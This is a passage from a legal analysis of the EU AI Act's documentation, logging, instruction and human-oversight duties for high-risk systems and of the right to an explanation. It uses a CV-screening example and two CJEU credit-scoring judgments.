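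The recruiter opens only 300 of the 3,000 CVs, so the tool in effect decides the outcome for the other 2,700 applicants. Without the profiling rule, the firm could still argue that the tool only does preparatory work for a recruiter who makes the real decision, and authorities would have to rebut that argument for each tool. The rule also covers the model that scored the woman who wanted a loan of €8,000.

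The provider initially decides whether its system is exempt. If it considers the system exempt, it must write down its assessment before selling the system, register the system and show the assessment to national authorities when they ask. Because no authority has to approve the exemption in advance, a firm that wrongly exempts itself may skip the technical file, the instructions and the other requirements for high-risk systems until an authority checks.

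Article 6(5) gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on classification, with a comprehensive list of practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. In July 2026, the legislators cited late guidance as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Guidelines, whether draft or final, can only interpret the exemption, so a provider could not rely on an example in them to exempt a tool that profiles applicants. To add, loosen or delete one of the four conditions, the Commission needs "concrete and reliable evidence" and has to adopt a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the Parliament or the Council can block.

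An employer can also become a provider without meaning to. If the supermarket chain used a general chatbot to rank the CVs instead of buying a screening tool, it would give the chatbot a new, high-risk purpose and, under Article 25, take on the provider's duties, including the technical file. The 2026 amendment specifies that the chatbot's maker must then supply enough documentation, disclose known limitations and ways in which the system fails, and give access for testing. The maker does not have these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer that ignored this restriction would still have to document the system, but might have no way to find out how it works.

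### The file for the authorities

Before selling the tool, the software firm must draw up technical documentation under Article 11. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which give a fuller account of how a system works than anything else these articles require. The firm must describe the system's general logic, its main design choices and the assumptions behind them, what it is "designed to optimise for", and the relevance of the different parameters. It must also explain where the training data came from and how it selected, labelled and cleaned them. The documentation must also include signed and dated test reports, measures of accuracy for particular groups, and an assessment of potentially discriminatory effects.

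What the tool optimises for matters to the man who scored 41. The firm may have trained it to pick out applicants who resemble people the chain hired before, or people who stayed in a job for more than a year. If recruiters used to favour school leavers, a tool trained to match past hires would learn to do the same, and his eleven years of experience might count against him. An inspector with the file could see which target the firm chose. The file's description of the tool's general logic would not show how it arrived at 41, because Annex IV does not require documentation of individual outputs.

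The firm must keep the file available to national authorities for ten years after putting the tool on the market, but it doesn't have to publish the file or give it to the supermarket chain. For most Annex III systems, including recruitment tools, the provider itself checks that the system meets the Act's requirements (the conformity assessment), with no need for an outside assessor. The file may therefore have no readers outside the firm unless an authority makes a reasoned request for it.

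Under the 2026 amendment, small and medium-sized enterprises, and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may give the Annex IV information in a simplified way, on a form that the Commission is to produce. The amendment did not change Articles 12, 13, 14 or 26, according to the official text in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of AI. However, a new provision allows the Commission to limit some requirements, including those on transparency, for systems in regulated products where the product's own safety law already gives equivalent protection. This provision does not cover CV tools.

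### Logs

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs are meant to help people identify risks, follow how the system performs after its sale, and monitor its operation. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

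The Act specifies the minimum contents of logs for only one group of systems, those that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Their logs must include the time of each use, the database searched and the input that produced a match. A CV tool's logs must provide traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". A careful firm would log the version of the model, the data it extracted from each CV, and the score. A less careful firm might log only that version 3.2 processed 3,000 files on a certain afternoon and argue that this was enough, although nobody could later use that log to reconstruct why the man scored 41.

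Even the fuller log records what happened but not why. It would be most useful for finding simple faults. If the tool had read "2014–2025" as a phone number and recorded no work experience, the log would show an empty field. The man would not see this, because these articles give him no right to the logs. If he complained eight months later, the log might no longer exist.

### The instructions for the employer

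Article 13 sets out what the provider must tell the supermarket chain. Its first paragraph requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems that are "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct, clear and comprehensible to deployers.

The instructions must state the tool's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that might reduce that accuracy, and foreseeable risks to fundamental rights. When appropriate, they must also cover how well the tool performs for particular groups and what input data it needs. In the example, the firm might have to warn that scores are less reliable for people with qualifications from outside the EU, or that the tool misreads two-column CVs.

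Two of the items directly concern explanation, and both are required only "where applicable". Article 13(3)(b)(iv) requires the instructions to describe the system's "technical capabilities and characteristics" for providing information "that is relevant to explain its output". Point (vii) requires them to include "information to enable deployers to interpret the output" and use it appropriately.

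The first of these describes how the tool can explain its scores. The firm might write that each score appears with the five items in the CV that raised or lowered it most, as calculated by SHAP. The second helps the recruiter interpret the score. Here the firm might write that the score estimates an applicant's chance of passing a first interview, and that a difference of less than six points is not meaningful. A recruiter could have either kind of information without the other. For example, a recruiter who sees the five items may still not know that scores of 41 and 46 are practically the same.

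### The people who oversee the tool

Article 14 requires the firm to build the tool so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The firm must supply it in a way that lets them understand its strengths and weaknesses, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stop it. Article 26 requires the chain to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

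They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. A firm could argue that a warning on the screen and an hour of training meet this requirement, even if recruiters go on accepting nearly every ranking. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether warnings or explanations reduce over-reliance. Separately, Article 4, as amended in 2026, requires companies to support their staff's general understanding of AI, but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

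Article 14 does not require a person to review every output. Remote biometric identification is the only use for which two people must separately confirm a result before anyone acts on it, and even that rule has exceptions. The recruiter using the CV tool must be able to set aside a score "in any particular situation", but she will do so only for applicants whose files she opens. If she never looks below the 300th place, her power to override does not help the man with a score of 41. The chain could have her read a random sample of low-scoring CVs each week. If the provider recommended this in the instructions as an oversight measure, the chain would have to take appropriate measures to follow the recommendation.

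### What the rejected candidate receives

Article 26 gives employers two duties to disclose their use of high-risk systems. Before using one at the workplace, an employer must inform affected workers and their representatives. An outside applicant is probably not a "worker" in this sense, though an employee seeking promotion through the same tool would be. The second duty covers outside applicants because it requires the deployer of an Annex III system that makes or helps make decisions about people to inform those people that they "are subject to the use of the high-risk AI system".

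The Act does not specify the form of the notice to outsiders or what else it must contain. It also does not say when they must be told, whereas workers must be told before the system is first used. One sentence in the job advertisement would probably be enough: "We use an AI system to help us assess applications."

| Information | Who produces or keeps it | Who receives it | Does the rejected candidate get it? |
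|---|---|---|---|
| Technical file (Article 11, Annex IV) | Software firm | National authorities, on request | No |
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Software firm and supermarket chain | National authorities, on request | No |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Software firm | Supermarket chain | No |
| Notice to the workforce (Article 26(7)) | Supermarket chain | Affected workers and their representatives | Only if he already works there |
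| Notice of use (Article 26(11)) | Supermarket chain | Everyone about whom the tool helps to decide | Yes |

Under these articles alone, the man learns that an AI system played a part, but not his score, what the tool measures, how accurate it is, or that nobody opened his CV. Any explanation has to come from Article 86 or from other law. Some deployers must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it and report the results to the authority. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies providing public services, and users of credit-scoring and certain insurance systems, but not to a supermarket chain hiring warehouse staff.

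Anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises systems on the market. The authority could then demand the technical file and the logs. Such grounds can be hard to find. Kyle Behm had them only because a friend told him his personality-test result and his father saw what it might mean. If the test had been a high-risk AI system under the Act, its provider would have had to record what it measured and examine its discriminatory effects. Behm would have received one sentence about its use, and would still have needed his friend and his father to take things further.

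The legislators' choice makes more sense if the aim is to make systems safer for everyone who encounters them. An authority can compare scores across thousands of applicants, which no single applicant can do. This part of the Act fits well with Krishnan's case for testing outcomes. It does very little for the informed self-advocacy that Vredenburgh argues for, because a person can't plan around a rule that only the employer and the authorities may read about.

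### Whether outputs must come with explanations

Article 13 does not specify how far the software firm must go to make a score understandable. On a technical reading of "sufficiently transparent", the firm has to make outputs explainable, either with a post-hoc method such as SHAP or by using an interpretable model. On a documentary reading, it can keep a model that nobody can follow, provided it tells the employer clearly what the scores mean and when to distrust them.

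The technical reading rests first on the requirement that systems be "designed and developed" to be transparent. The Act covers instructions in a separate paragraph, so this design duty would add little if good instructions were enough. The instructions must also describe "technical measures put in place to facilitate the interpretation of the outputs", and the provider must assess in the technical file which of these measures the overseers need.

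The recitals, which explain the law's purpose but create no duties themselves, give this reading some support. According to recital 72, deployers should be able to understand how a system works and what its strengths and limitations are. Recital 27 recalls the meaning that the Commission's expert group gave to transparency in 2019, which includes appropriate "traceability and explainability". Nannini's *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* takes broadly this view and describes the high-risk rules as requiring "embedded explainability capacities by design".

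Defenders of the documentary reading can point to the word "sufficiently" and to the next sentence of Article 13(1), which requires "an appropriate type and degree of transparency". Their best textual argument is that the instructions have to describe a system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable", so the legislators seem to have accepted that some lawful systems have no such ability.

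But "where applicable" also qualifies point (vii), on information that helps deployers to interpret the output. Article 13(1) requires every high-risk system to allow its deployer to do that. In point (vii), the phrase may mean "where the output is of a kind that needs interpreting", which would include a CV score but not a message that a file is unreadable. It can hardly mean "if the provider has chosen to offer it", because a provider could then avoid the main duty in Article 13(1) by offering nothing. The phrase therefore supports the documentary reading less than it first appears to.

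The drafting history favours the documentary reading more clearly. In its 2023 negotiating position, the European Parliament proposed that providers use all available technical means, in line with the state of the art, to make a system's output interpretable. That would have written the technical reading into Article 13. The final Act omits this requirement, although the negotiators kept a version of the right to explanation, which the Parliament had also proposed. There is some evidence for the technical reading, because the point about a system's ability to explain its output was added to the Commission's 2021 list. Nannini still cites that point by its temporary number, (iiia). The negotiators evidently wanted explanation to appear in the instructions, but did not impose a general duty to build it into systems.

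Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues, in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* (2023), make the fullest case for documentation, according to Nannini's summary. Their example is software that monitors students during exams, another high-risk use. They argue that its provider and deployer can meet the transparency and oversight requirements with comprehensive documentation, instructions and organisational measures, without explanation techniques or an interpretable model. They also doubt that existing techniques are good enough to make compulsory, because explanations can be unstable, there is no standard way to evaluate them, and they may make people rely on a system even more. These are serious objections to requiring technical explanations everywhere. However, the paper came out before legislators had settled the Act's final wording, so it cannot establish what that wording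 means.

The exam software's output is also easier to check than the CV tool's. If the software flags a second voice in the room at 10:42, an invigilator can play the recording and hear whether there was one, without knowing how the software detected it. A recruiter can't check a score of 41 this way. She can read the CV and form her own opinion, but that only shows whether her opinion matches the score. To judge whether the tool has misread a date or found a real weakness, she needs to know something about what produced the score.

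The most defensible reading is therefore that the requirement depends on what overseers have to be able to do. Good documentation may be enough if they can check an output against the facts. But general statistics alone seem insufficient for someone to "correctly interpret" an individual result that can't be checked this way, such as a score predicting how a person will behave, and decide whether to override it. Providers would still have some choice of method. They could, for example, use a short points table and print the points beside each score. Article 8 also requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, so the standard may rise as methods improve.

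None of these readings specifies how good the firm's explanation must be. Nannini notes that the Act has no measures for whether an explanation is relevant, complete or useful for taking action, and worries that providers will offer token explanations while withholding the important facts. An inspector might accept five plausible reasons listed beside a score even if they did not reflect how the model produced it.

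*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) suggests that providers attach a card to each explanation, describing how to interpret it and which conclusions it does not support. A recruiter might then read on the card that the five reasons hold only for applicants with similar careers. Günther and colleagues think such cards could help providers comply with Article 13, because the cards explain individual outputs and state the limits of those explanations. Their proposal combines the two readings, because the provider has to calculate where an explanation holds before documenting its limits. They have not yet tested with users whether the cards prevent misunderstandings.

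### The missing standards

In practice, the engineers, companies and others who write technical standards will largely choose between these readings. The Act sets requirements in general terms and relies on "harmonised standards" to turn them into specifications. The Commission asks two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that conforms to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity").

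The presumption is a considerable advantage. Without a standard, the software firm has to work out what "sufficiently transparent" demands and describe its solution in the technical file. If a published standard required a scoring system to show the main factors behind each score, a firm that followed it could cite the standard, and an authority would have to show what was still missing. The firm could still comply by other means. If the standard required only a well-organised manual, the documentary reading would prevail in most cases, regardless of how lawyers interpreted the drafting history.

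The standards are very late. According to the European Parliament's timeline, updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then extended it to August 2025, and CEN and CENELEC missed both dates. The first harmonised standard came out in October 2026. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its own procedures, and would not help the software firm decide what to show a recruiter. All the others, including those on transparency and human oversight, were still in development then.

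The Commission can write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies miss their deadline or deliver standards that do too little to protect fundamental rights. It may do so only if it does not expect to publish the reference of a suitable standard within a reasonable period. Common specifications create the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

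Nannini reports a proposal by Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt to involve the public in writing the standards, so that the standards reflect social consensus as well as expert opinion. A job applicant might want the standard to require different information from what a software vendor or a recruiter finds convenient. The Act calls for balanced representation of interests in standard-setting, but applicants seldom have the time and technical knowledge to take part.

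### Fines

The maximum fine for breaching the duties described here is €15 million or 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The better-known figures of €35 million and 7 percent apply only to practices the Act prohibits, such as social scoring. Article 99(4), which sets the lower maximum, covers Articles 11 to 14 indirectly, through providers' obligations under Article 16, the first of which is to make sure their systems meet all those requirements. It lists deployers' obligations under Article 26 separately.

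For small and medium-sized enterprises, and since the 2026 amendment also for small mid-caps, the maximum fine is the lower rather than the higher of the two amounts. If the software firm is a medium-sized enterprise with a turnover of €20 million, it risks at most €600,000 for selling a tool without proper instructions. A supermarket chain with a turnover of €2 billion risks up to €60 million for failing to tell applicants that it uses the tool.

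A company that gives authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request faces a separate maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1 percent of turnover, with the same rule for smaller companies. This could matter for the technical file, which an authority might ask to see only years after the firm wrote it. In setting a fine, authorities must consider how many people were affected, how much harm they suffered, and whether the company acted intentionally or negligently.

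## The right to an explanation in the AI Act and in court

The man who scored 41 may know from the job advertisement that the supermarket chain uses an AI system to help assess applications. If he asks why the chain rejected him, two EU laws could oblige it to answer. Article 86 of the AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation of an individual decision. The GDPR contains an older right, which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, interpreted in two cases about credit scores. Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right, so what it adds depends on the scope of those judgments.

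### The conditions of Article 86

According to *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the claim is against the deployer and concerns a decision the deployer takes. The man can therefore ask the supermarket chain for an explanation without having to find out which firm supplied the software. But the chain may know little about the tool beyond the instructions the supplier has to provide under Article 13.

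The right applies only if the deployer based the decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III. Article 86 excludes point 2 of that list, which covers critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply. It also excludes AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, and systems exempt from the high-risk class under Article 6(3). AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), an opinion piece from a Dutch research programme, warns that companies could use the Article 6(3) exemptions to exclude systems from the right. The makers of the CV tool and the loan model cannot lawfully do so, because both systems profile people.

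The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person to a similarly significant degree. Article 22 of the GDPR has nearly the same wording, and AlgoSoc expects courts to interpret the two alike. Recital 71 of the GDPR gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention, so being refused a job or a loan should be enough.

Finally, the person must consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The words "they consider" mean that the man does not have to prove discrimination before asking for information that might reveal it. The chain could dispute how much the rejection affected him, but would find it hard to deny that he considers it harmful.

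### What the deployer has to explain

The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". In the man's case, the chain might write that the tool scored and ranked all 3,000 CVs, that a recruiter opened only the top 300, and that his score of 41 placed him below them. He would then learn that nobody at the chain had read his CV, which he would not learn through any of the Act's other provisions.

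The main elements of the decision may include reasons that no computer produced. If a recruiter had read his CV and turned him down because he had no forklift licence, the chain would have to tell him so. A chain that wanted to reveal as little as possible might answer that the main element was his low score. That answer is hardly meaningful, since he wants the score itself explained, but Article 86 does not specify how fully the chain must explain what produced it.

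Article 86 also sets no deadline and gives no right to a new decision. If the man learns that the tool misread his dates of employment, he needs some other law to make the chain correct the error or reconsider his application.

### Whether the GDPR already contained such a right

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, companies may make significant decisions about people without human involvement only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and about the decisions' significance and expected consequences.

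Neither article mentions an explanation of the decision. Only recital 71 does, in a list of safeguards that should include the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this gave people a right to an explanation.

The case against a right to an explanation rested mainly on the text of the law. Recitals create no duties, and the legislators had left explanation out of the binding list in Article 22(3) of the GDPR. "Logic involved" could mean the logic of the system in general. On that reading, a bank could send every customer the same page about how it scores loan applications, without explaining why it refused a particular one.

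Supporters of the right argued from its purpose. A person who may contest a decision but does not know what it was based on can do little more than say that it feels wrong, so information that leaves them in that position is not very "meaningful". In April 2024, AlgoSoc thought the balance had shifted towards this view, partly because Advocate General Pikamäe, who advised the CJEU in the first of the two cases, had read Article 15(1)(h) as covering the reasons for a particular result. The Court does not have to follow such advice, and it answered the question itself only in the second case.

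### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, whom the Court called OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to name the factors in the calculation or their weights. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

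OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU ruled on 7 December 2023. Noguera's (2024) *Introductory Note* to the judgment describes it as the Court's first on Article 22.

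Article 22 applies only to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU read "decision" broadly, so that it can include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated the score automatically. On the effects, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The CJEU concluded that an agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, perform or end a contract.

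The judges worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would be both able and obliged to explain OQ's score to her. SCHUFA would not have to give her information about the logic of the score, because it had decided nothing. The bank could not explain it either, because banks generally do not know how an agency calculates its scores.

According to Noguera, companies had generally assumed that they stayed outside Article 22 if a person took the last step. After this judgment, whether Article 22 applies depends on how much that person's involvement changes the outcome. "Draws strongly" is a loose test. The Court relied on the finding about "almost all cases" and did not say what would follow if a bank's clerks overruled one low score in five. An applicant could not measure how often clerks overrule low scores, although the bank could do so from its own records.

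The ruling itself concerns a credit agency and a separate lender, whereas most of the banks in the ECB's workshops had built their own credit models. If a bank's clerks nearly always follow its model, the Court's reasoning seems to apply equally, since the bank could otherwise avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm".

Noguera expects the interpretation to spread to other fields, including insurance, housing and employment. In employment, it would help the man who scored 41. No recruiter made a choice about the 2,700 applicants below the cut, so the tool's ranking decided the outcome of their applications. He therefore has a strong argument that the chain made an automated decision about him, and that the GDPR entitles him to information about it even without Article 86.

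### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the ten-euro contract

The second case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy exempted it from telling her anything more, and lost in October 2019.

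The agency had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed showed very good credit standing. Yet the phone company had refused her because of an unfavourable assessment. In the terms used for loan models, the explanation was easy to understand but apparently not faithful.

CK still got nothing further, because the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the 2019 ruling, decided the agency had already done enough. She challenged that too, and the Vienna administrative court appointed an expert to say what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included the data the agency had used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check these, the agency would also have had to provide a list of scores it had calculated by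 the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Vienna court then asked the CJEU what the law required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the CJEU compared translations of the word "meaningful". The Dutch word is closer to "useful", the Romanian to "relevant" and the Spanish to "important", while the German and English words can suggest both that information is intelligible and that it has some value. The Court decided that these meanings complemented one another. It then considered the provision's purpose, and held that people cannot fully use their right to contest an automated decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. Article 15(1)(h) therefore gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result.

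The explanation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. It must show them, in a concise and intelligible form, which of their data the company used. The company must meet these requirements even if its calculation is complex, such as one that uses 500 decision trees.

A company also cannot satisfy the duty by handing over the algorithm, because the Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. A printout of all 500 trees would therefore not be an adequate answer to the applicant, however accurate it was. Most of the expert's list was also unsuited to CK, who could have received the formula and been no better able to argue with the phone company.

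The Court suggested a simpler explanation that the Vienna court could find sufficiently clear, which was to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, like telling the loan applicant about the €150 in monthly repayments, and the Court did not require it. A single sentence of that kind might also fail to meet the judgment's other requirements, because it leaves out the other data that the bank used, and its reliability depends on how the bank calculated it.

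"Actually applied" is the most demanding phrase in the judgment, because it legally requires an explanation to be faithful to how the decision was made. A plausible letter that blames the applicant's short credit history would break the law if her postcode mattered more. The Court also held that if the Vienna court found a difference between the favourable result the agency gave CK and the one behind the refusal, the agency had to explain it.

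The CJEU assumed that a company can explain its model both briefly and accurately. This is clearly possible for a points table. For a large model, a bank will probably rely on a post-hoc explanation that simplifies what the model did, and the CJEU did not say how much simplification the words "actually applied" allow. If no short explanation is accurate enough, the judgment makes no exception for the bank, and its safest course would be to use a simpler model.

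### Trade secrets

Companies had treated trade secrecy as almost sufficient grounds for refusing requests for explanations. Under recital 63 of the GDPR, access should not harm other people's rights, including trade secrets, but this should not lead to "a refusal to provide all information". In CK's case, the CJEU ruled that a company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

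Suppose a credit agency claims that the weight it gives to frequent changes of address is a secret. It would have to show the weight to the authority. The authority might decide that the applicant needs to know that her three moves in two years lowered her score, but that the agency can withhold the number of points, which a competitor would want.

Austrian law denied access, as a rule, whenever it would endanger a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not permit this, because the interests must be balanced case by case and a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance. Article 86(2) of the AI Act allows exceptions under EU or national law, but national exceptions must comply with EU law. A blanket national exception for trade secrets would face the same objection.

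This procedure also offers the best chance of finding out whether an explanation is true. CK had a right to check whether the agency held the correct data about her, but she could not tell from a letter how its model had used them. A data protection authority can demand all the information it needs, including the model. But it also needs staff and time, which the judgment could not provide. More than five years after her first court victory, CK was still waiting for Vienna's administrative court to decide what the agency had to tell her.

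### Two versions of one refusal

Under Article 86(3), the AI Act's right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not already provide that right. The European consumer organisation BEUC wants a strong right under the AI Act, but accepts in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR's right to an explanation does. Two versions of the €8,000 refusal show what Article 86 still covers.

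In the first version, the woman applies online, the model scores her, and the bank's website refuses her within seconds. This is an automated decision under Article 22. She can ask the bank for the procedure and principles that it actually applied to her data, and Article 86 adds little or nothing.

In the second version, a clerk receives the model's score along with the applicant's payslips and bank statements. He phones her about a gap in her employment, discusses the application with a colleague and refuses it because her fixed-term contract ends in four months. He has approved other people with worse scores. The bank did not draw strongly on the score, so Article 22 probably does not apply and would not entitle her to the explanation that CK won. Article 86 could fill this gap by requiring the bank to tell her that a model had scored her, what the clerk did with the score, and that the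 fixed-term contract was the main reason for the refusal.

| How the bank refuses the loan | Explanation under GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | Left to Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses automatically | Yes | Little or nothing |
| A clerk signs, but follows the score in almost every case | Probably yes, after the SCHUFA judgment | Little or nothing |
| A clerk weighs the score with other evidence and truly decides | Probably no | The score's role and the main elements of the clerk's decision |

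The last row depends on how much the clerk has to rely on the score before Article 86 applies. The article requires only that the decision be "on the basis of" the output, but Recital 171 refers to decisions based mainly on it, as does BEUC's summary of the right. If courts insist on "mainly", the new right could add almost nothing, because a refusal based mainly on a score is usually one in which the bank drew strongly on it, and the GDPR already covers those. Neither law would then require an explanation when the clerk truly decides.

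AlgoSoc favours the wider reading. It argues that the legislators must have had various roles in mind, from advisory to decisive, because the deployer has to explain the system's role in the procedure. This is the better argument, since a duty to describe the role would be rather pointless if the role were always the same, and a recital cannot change the article it introduces.

The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, which was due to apply from 20 November 2026, lets borrowers ask the lender for an explanation whenever automated processing of personal data forms part of the credit assessment. They can ask even if the decision was not fully automated. To the extent that the directive covers the woman's second refusal, Article 86 again does not apply. The Article 86 right should matter more in fields without a similar rule, such as recruitment, education and public benefits.

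AlgoSoc gives the example of a public body that uses an algorithm to select people for officials to investigate for suspected fraud. Because officials take the final decision, the GDPR's right will often not apply, even though the algorithm determined whom they investigated. AlgoSoc also mentions systems that use no personal data, such as those that organise work from anonymised location data. The GDPR does not cover these systems, but Article 86 could, since it does not require personal data.

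Article 86 may leave a gap where a bank buys credit scores from an agency. It gives people a right to an explanation from a deployer that takes a decision. If the agency runs the model and the bank only receives a score, the agency may be the sole deployer, although the bank takes the decision. If a bank clerk truly makes that decision, the applicant might then have no claim against either the bank or the agency. The CJEU closed a similar gap in the GDPR by treating the score as the decision. It could do the same here, but the wording of Article 86 makes that harder.

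### How much an explanation should reveal

BEUC, which represents more than 40 national consumer organisations, reads Article 86 very broadly. In its view, an explanation must let people recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as the use of biased data or a lack of proper validation or effective human oversight. They could then complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. BEUC also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse.

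The CJEU worked out what the GDPR's explanation must contain by asking which rights people need it for. BEUC applies the same method to the AI Act and concludes that a right to complain is useless without the information to support a complaint. It quotes a 2019 article by the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who observed that what transparency requires often follows from other rights: people need to see the errors to use a right to correction, and the factors used to exercise a right against discrimination. BEUC also cites another CJEU case, *Ligue des droits humains*, for the principle that people need enough information to decide whether going to court is worthwhile.

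The method is sound, and recital 171 supports it by saying that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. But BEUC's conclusion goes too far. Article 86 lists what the deployer has to explain, and this does not include the quality of the training data or the validation of the model. The Act puts those in the technical file, which goes to the authorities and which the supermarket chain may never see. A right "to obtain" an explanation also suggests that the person has to ask for it. BEUC seems to concede that the present text does not settle the matter, since it offers its proposals for guidelines that the Commission and the EU's data protection authorities were to issue, and says that legislators should consider clarifying the Act if guidelines prove insufficient.

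A more modest version of the argument is easier to defend. If the chain has to describe the tool's role honestly, the man learns that no person read his CV. That alone may give him grounds to complain about human oversight, and the authority can then demand the technical file.

AlgoSoc, by contrast, considered the right's added value limited, given the Act's other safeguards and the broad right already in the GDPR. The Commission had left the right out of its 2021 proposal because it expected testing, risk management and human oversight to prevent most harm, and documentation to help people get redress afterwards. AlgoSoc suggested that people might find it easier to ask a national court for the system's technical documentation and logs than to use the right.

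The 2025 judgment strengthened the point about overlap, because it confirmed the GDPR right that AlgoSoc could only predict. The suggestion about court documents is less convincing, because someone refused a warehouse job is unlikely to sue for a technical file they could not understand. AlgoSoc still concluded that the AI Act right is useful as a last resort, since a person can use it by writing to the decision-maker, without starting legal proceedings.

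### When the right begins

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The July 2026 amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. Those sections cover classification, the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendment did not change its wording. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, so on a literal reading the right has existed since then.

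A bank could reply that Article 6, which makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1. The bank would argue that until Article 6 applies, no credit model is legally a high-risk system, so Article 86 doesn't cover any. The applicant could answer that Annex III already lists credit scoring, and that the legislators postponed other provisions by name and could have included Article 86.

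Article 111(2) gives the bank a better argument, because it exempts systems already in use when the high-risk rules begin to apply on 2 December 2027, unless their design later changes significantly. Any system a bank uses in, say, March 2027 will have been in service before that date. The exemption's wording is not limited to Chapter III, and if it covers the whole Act, no bank owes an Article 86 explanation for a decision in March 2027.

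The applicant could argue for a narrower exemption, because its obvious purpose is to save companies from redesigning systems they already use, and a bank can explain a refusal without redesigning anything. The bank still has the stronger argument from the text. The practical arrangements also support its position, because the postponed rules include the duties to notify people that a high-risk system is in use and to supply instructions to deployers. Only the CJEU could settle the question for the whole EU. A person who wants an explanation before December 2027 should rely on the GDPR wherever it applies.

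The exemption may matter even more after that date. A private bank might never owe an explanation under Article 86 if it keeps an old model unchanged and its clerks truly make the decisions. If it let the same model decide alone, it would owe an explanation under the GDPR immediately.

### What has changed since the judgments

In OQ's case, the CJEU held that Article 22 lays down a prohibition in principle, which binds companies even if nobody invokes it. SCHUFA therefore needed an exception. The Wiesbaden court thought that only one provision of German data protection law could provide it, but seriously doubted that it did, because the provision regulates the use of scores and not their production. The CJEU interprets EU law but leaves national courts to decide disputes, so it left this question to the Wiesbaden court. It added that SCHUFA would be breaking the prohibition if it had no valid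 legal basis.

Credit agencies can respond by persuading banks to rely less on their scores, which would take the scores outside Article 22 but also make them less valuable to sell. They can also make the scores easier to explain. By 2025, SCHUFA had announced a new score built from 12 published criteria, with points that consumers can follow themselves. A points table of that size is an interpretable model, so the agency can describe the procedure it actually applied without a post-hoc method. The two judgments did not require a simpler model, but they made a complicated, secret one harder to defend.

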